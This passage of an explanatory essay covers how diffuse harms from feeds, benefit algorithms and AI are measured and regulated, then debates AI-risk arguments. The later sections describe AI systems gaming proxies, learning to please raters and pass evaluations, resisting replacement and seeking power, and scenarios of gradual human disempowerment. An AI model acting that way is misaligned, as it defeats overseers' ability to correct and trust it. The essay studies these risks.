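As a first step, Amy Orben of Cambridge and Nathan Matias of Cornell propose public registers for reporting harm, like those for polluted waterways or car crashes, according to the University of Cambridge. Officials could also record in existing databases, such as death records, when digital technology was involved. A register can connect people who would otherwise never meet. If fifty people report the same strange letter from a benefits agency, a clerical mistake is a much less likely explanation than if one person does. But nobody knows how many others did not report, so a register cannot show how common a problem is.

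Test accounts do not depend on anyone noticing a harm. For *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) built a program that operates the TikTok app as a user would, liking some videos and skipping others, and learns which actions bring it more of a chosen kind. A second program rates each video from 0 to 1 for how closely it fits the topic, and again for how negative it is. If the auditors want the most negative videos on a topic, the target is (1, 1), and the reward for each video is

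reward = 1 − (distance from the target)/√2

A video rated 0.7 for topic and 0.6 for negativity is 0.5 away from the target and gets a reward of 0.65. The program got TikTok to show it twice as much negative content about mental health as a control account. An audit like this shows what the feed will offer someone who keeps responding to such videos, but not how many teenagers respond that way or how the videos affect them. Data donated by real users would help answer the first question.

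To measure a feature's effect on people, a company can withhold it from a random group of users for several months. This can go badly when the feature protects users, as a case at TikTok shows. *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users* (Reddick, 2026) describes an internal review of the account of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who killed himself in 2022. TikTok had changed its algorithm to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects, but had withheld the change from a control group that included Nasca. In his last two weeks he viewed more than 7,500 videos, 73 per cent of which were about sadness or personal struggles. *TikTok withheld a safety fix from millions, document shows* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the group contained about 15 million Americans. Two US senators accused TikTok of testing whether protecting users would cost it money, and asked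 why the group had included minors. TikTok told Bloomberg, which first reported the review, that it continues to invest significantly in safety.

Without a comparison group, it is hard to find out whether a protection works. Doctors running trials also withhold unproven treatments from some patients, but those patients agree to take part, and independent monitors can stop a trial early. Companies could ask for consent and appoint independent monitors too, leave out children, and withhold the protection from far fewer people. They could also withhold the feature they suspect of causing harm instead of the protection against it.

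Repeated surveys and population statistics can include people who never use a system but live among those who do. Facebook's surveys in 2018 showed dissatisfaction that its main measures had missed. Because the causes of population trends are hard to identify, this monitoring is better for deciding where to investigate than for establishing what happened.

### How many people a study needs

Detecting a slight effect on almost everyone takes a very large study. Suppose researchers give a feature to one group, keep it from another of the same size, and compare average wellbeing. The averages will differ a little by chance alone. If wellbeing has a standard deviation of 1 and each group has n people, the typical size of this chance difference, called the standard error, is √(2/n).

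Under the usual 5 per cent threshold, researchers treat a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. They also want a good chance of detecting an effect that exists, and 80 per cent is the usual standard for this chance, known as *power*. To reach it, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold. For an effect of 0.03 SD, about the size of the fall in polarisation in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, this gives

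0.03 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²/0.03² ≈ 17,400 people in each group

Because the formula squares the effect, an effect half as large needs four times as many people.

Researchers need fewer people if they also measure the same people's wellbeing before the study. Much of the variation in wellbeing at the end was already there at the start, and researchers can subtract what the first measurement predicts. If the two measurements have a correlation of r, this multiplies the unexplained variance, and therefore the required sample, by 1 − r². The table gives the number of people needed in each group.

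| True effect | No earlier measurement | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 1,180 | 800 | 300 |
| 0.03 SD | 17,400 | 13,100 | 8,900 | 3,300 |
| 0.01 SD | 157,000 | 118,000 | 80,000 | 30,000 |

A large platform can compare a small held-back group with everyone else. Nearly all the chance error then comes from the small group, which needs half as many people as each group in an evenly split trial, or about 8,700 to detect an effect of 0.03 standard deviations. TikTok's held-back group of 15 million was big enough to detect a change of less than 0.001 standard deviations in anything the app records automatically. Surveys require a larger group because many people don't respond. If one person in 20 answers, the company has to hold back 174,000 people to get 8,700 responses, and those who answer may differ from those who don't.

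Researchers need to assign whole communities to each version to capture users' effects on one another. People in the same community tend to resemble each other, so each extra member adds less information. The sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of people measured in each community and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between communities. If m is 100 and ρ is 0.01, the factor is 1.99, and each version needs about 34,700 people in 347 communities. But if changing everyone's feed doubles the effect to 0.06 SD, a quarter of that sample is enough.

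Averages hide severe harm to a few people, so a trial would have to be enormous to find it. If one person in 1,000 loses one standard deviation (SD) of wellbeing, the average effect is 0.001 SD, and the formula gives a sample size of 15.7 million people in each group.

Checking a random sample of cases takes far less work, provided that somebody can establish the right answer for each one. In the invented debt program, 3 per cent of the 400,000 demands were wrong. An auditor who checked 100 of them at random would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. A check of 400 would typically find an error rate of about 3 per cent, give or take 1.7 percentage points, which implies between 5,300 and 18,700 wrong demands. Even the lower figure would justify stopping the program to find the cause.

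### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires large online services to look for harms of this kind themselves. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that at least 10 per cent of the EU's population visits each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify, and it added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox in August 2026. Each company must assess its service's "systemic risks" every year and act to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to elections, public health and children's wellbeing. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

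The European Commission does not have to prove that a service injured any particular person before fining it. In May 2026 it fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate risk assessment that relied on general information about online shopping, according to *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026). Testers bought products from the site for the Commission, and a very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests. In October the Commission accepted a plan under which Temu will study its own platform and examine whether its recommendations spread illegal goods, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports.

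In November 2026 the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's "For You" feed draws users into "rabbit holes" of videos about sadness, self-harm and body image. *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that investigators deliberately chose videos that were legal and broke none of TikTok's rules. A person who checked any one of these videos might find nothing wrong with it. Officials argued that the damage comes from seeing hundreds or thousands like it.

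The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists and psychiatrists. They found that refreshing the feed helped only briefly and that tapping "not interested" stopped working after a while. The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations on what users say they want, rather than on signals such as viewing time. A bill it proposed in September, the KIDS Act, would ban platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. TikTok can still challenge the finding.

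A company can also identify a risk every year without reducing it. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued a preliminary finding against Meta over scam adverts on Facebook and Instagram. According to Xinhua's *EU says Meta breaches Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk appeared in all four of Meta's annual assessments and stayed largely unchanged. Among other steps, the Commission wants Meta to share early warnings with banks. This seems sensible, because a bank may see payments from many victims of the same scam who don't know about each other.

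The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, welcomes the Commission's willingness to test companies' assessments against outside evidence in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement* (2026). It cites a preliminary finding that Meta's assessment of the risks to children under 13 was "incomplete and arbitrary". These cases show that the law can expose a poor assessment, but most are unfinished and Temu's plan is only a few weeks old, so there is not yet evidence from them that the law has reduced harm.

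### Access to data and the case for privacy

The DSA gives researchers two routes to companies' data. One requires platforms to give qualifying researchers public data, such as posts and view counts. In the rule's first year, researchers faced inconsistent forms, delays and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. The Commission found in December 2025 that X had broken this rule. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* lists restrictive eligibility rules, slow reviews and tight quotas among X's failings.

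The second route covers private data, such as the recommendations each user received. A national regulator vets the researchers, and Ireland's regulator does much of this vetting because most of the large platforms have their European base there. The system opened in October 2025. By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests, and none had obtained any data (Brandstätter, 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*).

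Elsewhere, platform data has become harder for researchers to access. X ended free access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used research tool, in 2024. Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, asks who will be able to check whether new protections, such as those in Meta's American settlement, work. Gardener (2026), in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*, reports that an independent British taskforce concluded in September 2026 that researchers still face significant barriers.

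Companies' concerns about privacy are reasonable. A list of the videos someone watched can reveal an illness or sexual orientation, and removing their name may not be enough to hide who they are. Even anonymous totals can expose a group, as when data from exercise apps revealed where military personnel were. EU rules require vetted researchers to protect personal data, request only what their study needs and publish their results free of charge (European Commission, 2025).

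These conditions seem reasonable, but privacy is a weak reason to refuse most requests. To learn whether a new ranking doubled the share of sad videos in teenagers' feeds, a researcher needs only two percentages, not anyone's viewing history. When a study does need individual histories, researchers can send their program to run on the company's computers and receive only the totals. They must still trust that the company supplied complete data, so a regulator should be able to inspect a random sample.

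### Rules for public agencies

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classifies systems that assess people's eligibility for public benefits as high-risk. Before using one, a public body must assess its effect on fundamental rights and register its use, and people affected by a decision can ask for an explanation. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them by up to 16 months.

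These rights help individuals more than the DSA does, but they are less useful for revealing a pattern. An explanation could help one person contest a debt without showing that 12,000 others had the same problem. The Act also excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, so it would probably not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula.

Public agencies are easier to audit than platforms in one respect, because the law usually determines what a claimant should have received and there is no similar standard for a user's feed. American states already re-examine a random sample of food stamp cases, including some refusals. A similar check on Robodebt could have revealed its error rate within months, if the reviewers had been free to question its income averaging.

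### Whether finding nothing is reassuring

Many trials that alter people's social media feeds have found no detectable effect on attitudes. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues argue in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) that such trials will generally underestimate the effect on society. They cite a Facebook experiment in which some users could tell others that they had voted and see how many people had done the same. It produced about 60,000 extra votes directly and another 280,000 through users' friends. A study limited to the direct effect would have missed more than four-fifths of the extra votes.

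A trial can also mislead if it is too short. Two weeks after quitting, smokers are irritable and have often gained weight, so a trial of that length might suggest that smoking was good for them. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that social media companies have long known how to assign whole clusters of connected users to the same test condition when they test products, yet the academic studies with Meta assigned users individually.

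Sceptics can reply that a null result from a large trial still makes a large direct effect very unlikely. If a trial with 17,400 people in each group produces an estimate of zero, the margin of error is about ±0.021 SD. If the total effect exceeded the direct one by the same ratio as in the voting experiment, that 0.021 SD would become 0.12 SD. But there is no reason to expect the same ratio for wellbeing or polarisation, and, as Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept, people's reactions to one another can also dampen an effect. If critics treat every null result as a failure of measurement, their own view cannot be tested.

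A null result from a good trial is reassuring about the change and period that the trial covered. Anyone who believes the real harm lies elsewhere should name a study that could find it and say in advance what result would change their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining methods that rely on different assumptions. If a trial, a natural experiment and a survey all reach the same conclusion, a single faulty assumption is unlikely to explain it.

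### Who should have to prove what

Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, describe a debate among scientists about whether and how digital technologies do harm. In their view, companies benefit from the delay in settling it. Companies leave much of the safety research to universities, which lack the money and data to do it quickly. Without strong evidence, governments hesitate to regulate, and companies then have even less reason to pay for research.

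Orben and Matias propose "minimum viable evidence", a lower threshold for starting to test a remedy. Panels of experts or affected people could set the threshold for each case, and it would fall further if a company obstructed independent research or hid its own safety tests. Researchers would then test safer designs while still investigating the harm.

Opponents can fairly object that no company could prove a product harmless, because some effects will always be too small for the latest study to detect. Weak evidence also produces more false alarms, and a mistaken restriction can itself do harm, for example by cutting isolated teenagers off from friends. *From social media to artificial intelligence* (Mansfield, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) emphasises correcting persistent weaknesses in research on young people before a wave of studies on AI arrives.

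These objections count more against bans than against what Orben and Matias propose, since a company can reverse a trial of a new design within days. It makes sense to require more evidence for measures that are costly or hard to undo. Who should produce that evidence is a separate question, and there is a strong case for making companies do it, because they hold the data and can run the trials. The DSA partly reflects this division. Temu had to assess its own risks properly, but the Commission had to show that it had not.

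### Whether a harm index would become a target

Suppose a regulator published a yearly harm score for each platform, based on how many users reported feeling worse after using it. Campbell's law suggests that companies would be tempted to manipulate the score. A company could lower its score without improving its feed by surveying people who had just watched something funny. If the score counted complaints, the company would have a reason to hide the reporting button. In November 2026 Meta promised to make illegal content easier to report, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. A score that counted complaints could make Meta look worse for this improvement.

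The US food stamp programme shows that the worry is realistic. The federal government penalises states with high error rates, but the states carry out the first review of the sampled cases. In 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each agreed to pay about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased these reviews to lower their reported error rates. The government published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016 because the data were unreliable.

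Supporters of an index can answer that platforms already have a target, engagement, and that nothing competes with it if nobody measures harm, so even a rough measure may be better than none. A regulator could also use the score only to decide which companies to investigate. Companies would then gain little by improving a score that was already acceptable, though those near the threshold would still be tempted to cheat.

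The food stamp case suggests that outsiders should collect the data. The Commission has gone further with TikTok by keeping its test methods secret to make them harder for platforms to game. But secrecy also prevents independent researchers from checking whether the tests are sound. A regulator could instead publish each test after using it and then switch to a new one.

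## Whether more capable AI would make the pattern worse

No one has yet observed highly capable AI running most of an economy, so any claim about how it would affect diffuse harms is an extrapolation. It starts from a mechanism already observed, such as a feed that learns to provoke replies, and adds reasons to think the mechanism would grow or shrink as systems improve. Inquiries, trials and audits can provide evidence that the mechanism exists, but they provide little evidence about how it would change in more capable systems.

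### "You get what you measure"

The best-known case that more capable AI would make the problem worse is "What failure looks like" (2019), by Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI. It describes what could happen if developers fail to solve *alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Its first part, "You get what you measure", has three main premises.

Machine learning helps most with goals that someone can measure quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try thousands of messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is harder, because no quick result shows whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects the gap between the two kinds of task to widen, because software can search through far more strategies than people can.

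The second premise is that people will repair bad proxies for a while. Suppose a city has 1,000 burglaries a month and residents report 60 per cent of them. A program told to reduce the 600 reports could recommend patrols that prevent 100 burglaries, leaving 540 reports, or a longer reporting form that cuts the reporting rate to 45 per cent, leaving 450. It recommends the form. The city notices, bans changes to the form and adds a victim survey to the program's target.

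The third premise is that the repairs eventually become too complicated for people to make unaided. The city might hand the survey to a second program and judge that program by how rarely officials dispute its findings. If it learns to ask questions whose answers officials don't dispute, both programs can meet their targets while burglaries rise. Christiano adds that large-scale reform would then have to overcome millions of systems whose targets it threatens, and that a country that slowed down could fall behind economically and militarily.

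People might never all agree that something had gone wrong. They would be getting richer for a time, and most published figures would look good.

The first two premises describe things that already happen. The third has small precedents. Facebook planned to judge a fix to its "meaningful social interactions" measure partly by that same measure, and OpenAI tested a model trained on thumbs-up ratings by counting thumbs-up ratings. But people found both faults, so these cases show only that a correction can depend on the proxy it is meant to correct. They are not evidence that the situation would become permanent.

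Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, tries to fill this gap with five ways in which bad proxies could become permanent: (1) competitors may be unable to agree to stop using them, (2) people who profit may capture the regulators, (3) it may be unclear whether society is better or worse off, (4) society may come to depend on the systems, and (5) the systems may resist being replaced. Clarke illustrates the first, third and fifth with the British colonisation of New Zealand. Each Māori chief needed guns because rival chiefs had them, and trade with the British brought real benefits at first, but the British later turned to manipulation, confiscation and war.

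Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who reviewed the post, thinks that dependence and resistance matter most. Christiano also stressed resistance in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP. He said people would eventually be unable to undo the changes because almost everyone active in the world, by then mostly AI systems, would not want them undone.

### Ngo's objections and Christiano's replies

About two years after the essay, Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected that such an extraordinary claim needed much more evidence. He argued that new technology usually does more good than harm, that people usually restrict the uses that hurt them, and that a slow catastrophe would give them time and an unusually good reason to act.

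Ngo also doubts that competition would force institutions to give up so much control. Voters barely scrutinise legislation, so politicians have little need to optimise every law for re-election. The largest technology companies have enough cash to forgo some profit, and governments already regulate finance and health care to prevent much smaller risks. An organisation that pursues a bad proxy may also damage itself, for example by keeping customers this month in ways that drive them away next year.

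Christiano replied that the argument does not require fiercer competition. Organisations with measurable goals already tend to do better, partly because such goals keep their members working in the same direction. If AI makes those goals easier to pursue, these organisations will control a growing share of resources. Long-term growth and survival are also measurable, so a company can avoid the mistake about customers that Ngo described and still ignore everything else that people value.

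Christiano's argument seems stronger on this point, at least for diffuse harm. A company that drives away its own customers will eventually notice, but German petrol stations that raised their margins after adopting pricing software had no such warning, because drivers bore the cost.

They also disagreed about whether the danger requires *agents*, meaning systems that make and carry out plans of their own. A narrow program trained on crime reports could discover that a longer reporting form reduces them. To stop journalists and academics from finding out, it would have to foresee what they would do over months or years. Ngo argued that only a system with something like human-level reasoning could do this, and that such a system could probably also learn to follow a vague instruction such as "make the city safer". If it deceived people instead, the problem would be the familiar one of an agent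 with the wrong goals.

Christiano answered that the essay was never meant to exclude such systems. In its scenario, the AI understands what it is doing, but people do not understand how AI systems work and so choose among them by trial and error. On this view, Facebook's feed steers the world towards polarisation only in the sense that a toaster steers it towards toast. The worry is about systems whose power to steer grows as the technology improves. Christiano has since written that the damage would become permanent mainly through AI systems seeking power for themselves. He thereby largely concedes Ngo's point about permanent damage, though feeds and debt programs show that serious temporary harm does not require an agent.

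By the end of the exchange, much of the dispute had narrowed to the technical question of whether careful evaluation would expose a system that had merely learned to please its raters. Developers train a system on feedback they can collect many thousands of times, but they can evaluate the finished system much more carefully. Suppose they train an assistant on ratings people give a week after receiving its advice, then check the advice after a year. Ngo expects the yearly check to expose an assistant that has merely learned to please, because its training never rewarded fooling that check. Thousands of researchers might also spend years studying the most important systems.

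Christiano thinks an assistant could learn the general aim of doing whatever its evaluators will rate highly, and so pass the yearly check too. Its advice might still be bad over a century, which nobody can test in time. He put the chance that a serious effort would produce the intended behaviour between 25 and 75 per cent, and on balance expects people to avoid catastrophe, so the disagreement is smaller than the essay's title suggests.

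### Scenarios without a villain

Critch and Russell illustrate much of their classification of risks with invented stories, rather than arguing from premises in this way. Four of their six categories involve no one who wants to do harm. The nervous email assistant is one of these stories, and the others depend on different causal steps.

In "The Production Web", companies buy software that automates management and later almost every other job. Firms that keep human workers cannot match the automated firms' prices. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, in a loop that runs from raw materials through construction to robots and back. Once the loop can sustain itself without human workers or customers, nothing in it rewards the companies for protecting people, and they gradually use up farmland and drinking water. By then people depend on the companies for basic needs. The story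 assumes that the loop can become self-sustaining and that governments fail to act before it does.

"The Indulging Advice Bot" requires much less capable technology. A chatbot that helps people with stress does well in a six-month test, and almost nobody regrets using it. More than half of people in their twenties then come to use it, and it often advises them to get some distance from whatever is causing their stress. When several friends get the same advice, leaving a job or college seems more normal, and whole groups leave together. The test missed this because it did not include groups of friends. Trials that change one person's feed have the same weakness, so this is probably the most plausible of the stories.

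"The Corrupt Mediator" describes governments that negotiate through software trained to increase its own use. The software settles small disputes quickly while making the underlying treaties so complicated that governments cannot manage without it. In "Harmful A/B Testing", a company's automatic experiments show that it gains users when existing users create problems for each other that only its products can solve. Employees complain, but the company is making money, and outside auditors cannot understand the system well enough to prove anything. Facebook's delay in reducing the weight of the angry emoji shows part of this pattern, though its staff understood their formula fairly well.

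These stories help show where safeguards might fail. They include no estimate of how likely the events they describe are, and each assumes that regulators and the public respond too late.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) offers a more general reason why the response might come too late. It argues that governments, economies and cultures serve people reasonably well today largely because they need people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, labour receives about 60 per cent of national income and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, these institutions can prosper without serving people well.

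This causal step differs from Christiano's because it does not require anyone to have chosen a bad proxy. Proxies come in later, where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively. Each institution can also weaken the others, as when companies that profit from automation use the money to influence elections and public opinion.

The loss of influence could be hard to see. Suppose an economy grows from 100 to 1,000 units while household spending doubles from 70 to 140. Every household could be twice as rich, but households' share of total spending would fall from 70 to 14 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment, as distinct from absolute disempowerment, in which people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

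Based on their study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues suggest that workers will compete with people who use AI assistants before they compete with independent AI. If those people win because they are faster, but their work reflects values that are not really theirs, the economy could drift even though a person still approves everything.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political version of the pattern. When selective outrage drives governments, human deliberation looks inefficient, so they delegate more to AI. Officials then lose the skills they no longer use, become unable to challenge the AI's decisions, and cannot take back control. Each of these five steps is possible, but even if each had an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five happening would be about one in three.

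The most detailed reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments can tax any income that AI systems earn. The leaders of a few governments and AI companies would still have strong reasons to keep control and could ask truthful AI advisers how to keep it. The reply estimates that disempowerment of all humans despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by badly aligned AI.

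Kulveit has answered that legal ownership does not guarantee control. Property rights and taxes depend on the state, and in Britain officials still act in the name of a king who decides very little. A critic pointed out that English kings lost their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. The example shows that formal authority can outlast real power, but not that power can be lost without anyone noticing.

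For the study of diffuse harm, this reply's concession matters as much as its objection, because if most people lost influence and a small elite kept it, the harm to everyone else would still be enormous.

### Accumulative risk

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts sudden, "decisive" AI catastrophes with "accumulative" ones. In Kasirzadeh's main scenario, several lesser harms, including manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, economic disruption and violations of rights, build up together. According to the summary in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), such disruptions weaken society's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

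A town that needs six water pumps and has ten can lose one a year for four years without running short of water. If a storm then breaks a fifth pump and causes a shortage, people blame the storm. The argument holds only if damage accumulates faster than people repair it. If the town replaces one pump a year, it never runs out of spares.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team neglect repair, because their feedback loops only make things worse and the public in their scenarios hardly fights back. People have fought back in the past. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. A uniform global decline also seems unlikely because countries differ. The European Union's labour protections may soften job losses, and China's government tightly controls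 how companies use AI. Jedlička does not conclude that the future is safe, and thinks fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

Resistance is likely to work better against some harms than others. Students in England all received their 2020 grades on the same morning and got them overturned in four days, whereas Robodebt continued for about three years despite heavy public criticism. Mass unemployment would be easy to see, so Jedlička's objection is stronger against the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* than against a slow change in what people believe or whom they trust.

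*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* distinguishes between people losing meaningful influence and losing every realistic means of regaining it, which these scenarios can conflate. Permanent disempowerment requires both. Dependence on AI does not establish either one. People depend on electricity companies, for example, but can still regulate them.

### The case that better AI would help

Institutions often use proxies because measuring the intended goal is too expensive. AI could make it cheaper. Facebook's 2018 formula did not account for the content of comments, but in 2024 Piccardi and colleagues used a language model that could identify hostile political posts by their content. A general-purpose system may not need a numerical target if, as Ngo expects, it can follow instructions in ordinary language.

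AI could also expose bad proxies. The invented benefits agency sent 400,000 demands, of which 12,000 were wrong. Suppose a program had checked every file before the letters went out, and had correctly classified 95 per cent of the wrong demands and 95 per cent of the correct ones. It would have flagged 11,400 wrong demands and 19,400 correct ones. Staff could then have found 95 per cent of the errors by examining 30,800 files instead of 400,000, though the program would have missed the other 600 errors.

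Corrections could also become easier. OpenAI restored an earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day, whereas the Dutch government is still working through the records of individual families. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* adds that millions of AI systems could work on alignment while the problem is still developing. If they are honest enough to make some progress, each generation could help to improve the next. On this view, a world of slightly misaligned AI would soon become either much better or much worse.

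Shah argues that a biased program may still be better than the biased people it replaces, and that researchers can inspect a program's workings more easily than a brain. Clarke agrees, but notes that choosing the program may also entrench it, so a small advantage now could lead to harm if later systems are harder to remove.

Better measurement helps only if someone with power over the system wants to use it or has to, whereas most of this case assumes that institutions fail because they lack information. Sometimes they do lack it, as when hospitals used cost to predict illness without realising that this harmed Black patients. But government lawyers had warned the officials behind Robodebt, and Facebook's staff had warned its managers. In August 2026 X still ranked posts by adding up predicted user actions, although language models could by then be used to assess what a post said.

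According to the same reply, consumers might supply the pressure, because people whose AI serves them badly will fare visibly worse and others will copy those who choose better. The evidence from chatbots is discouraging. When Ibrahim and colleagues let people choose between versions of a chatbot, just over half chose the flattering one, and the measured harm was too small for a friend to notice.

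A better measure is still an imperfect proxy. If a company trains its feed to satisfy a language model's judgement of what is good for users, the feed may learn to exploit that model's mistakes. The checker in the benefits example would approve every false debt if it relied on the agency's assumption that people earn the same amount each fortnight.

### Observations that would favour each side

Both sides expect economic growth, so it would not settle the dispute. Rising satisfaction scores would not settle it either, because they would occur both in Christiano's scenario and in a successful outcome. The following observations would be more informative.

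| What to observe | Suggests the pattern is growing | Suggests correction is keeping up |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on the training score and in a careful evaluation a year later | The gap widens as systems improve | The gap narrows |
| A company's response to a better but less profitable measure | It keeps the old objective | It changes the objective |
| Time from the discovery of a fault to its repair | Lengthens | Shortens |
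| Errors made by a system and by the AI that checks it | Mostly the same | Mostly different |
| A planned shutdown of an important system | The institution cannot function | Staff or another system take over |
| Governments that come to rely less on taxes from wages | They respond less to voters | They respond as much as before |

Researchers could begin with the first row, since it tests the main technical disagreement between Ngo and Christiano. They could train assistants of increasing ability on immediate ratings, then have independent experts judge the results of the assistants' advice a year later. The experts would have to keep those judgements out of training, or the later evaluation would become another training target.

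The shutdown test is easier to run. A benefits agency could decide a random sample of claims without its software for a month each year, and record how long the work takes and how many decisions change. If the staff can no longer decide claims on their own, the agency has lost a means of correction, even if the software would have decided every claim that month correctly.
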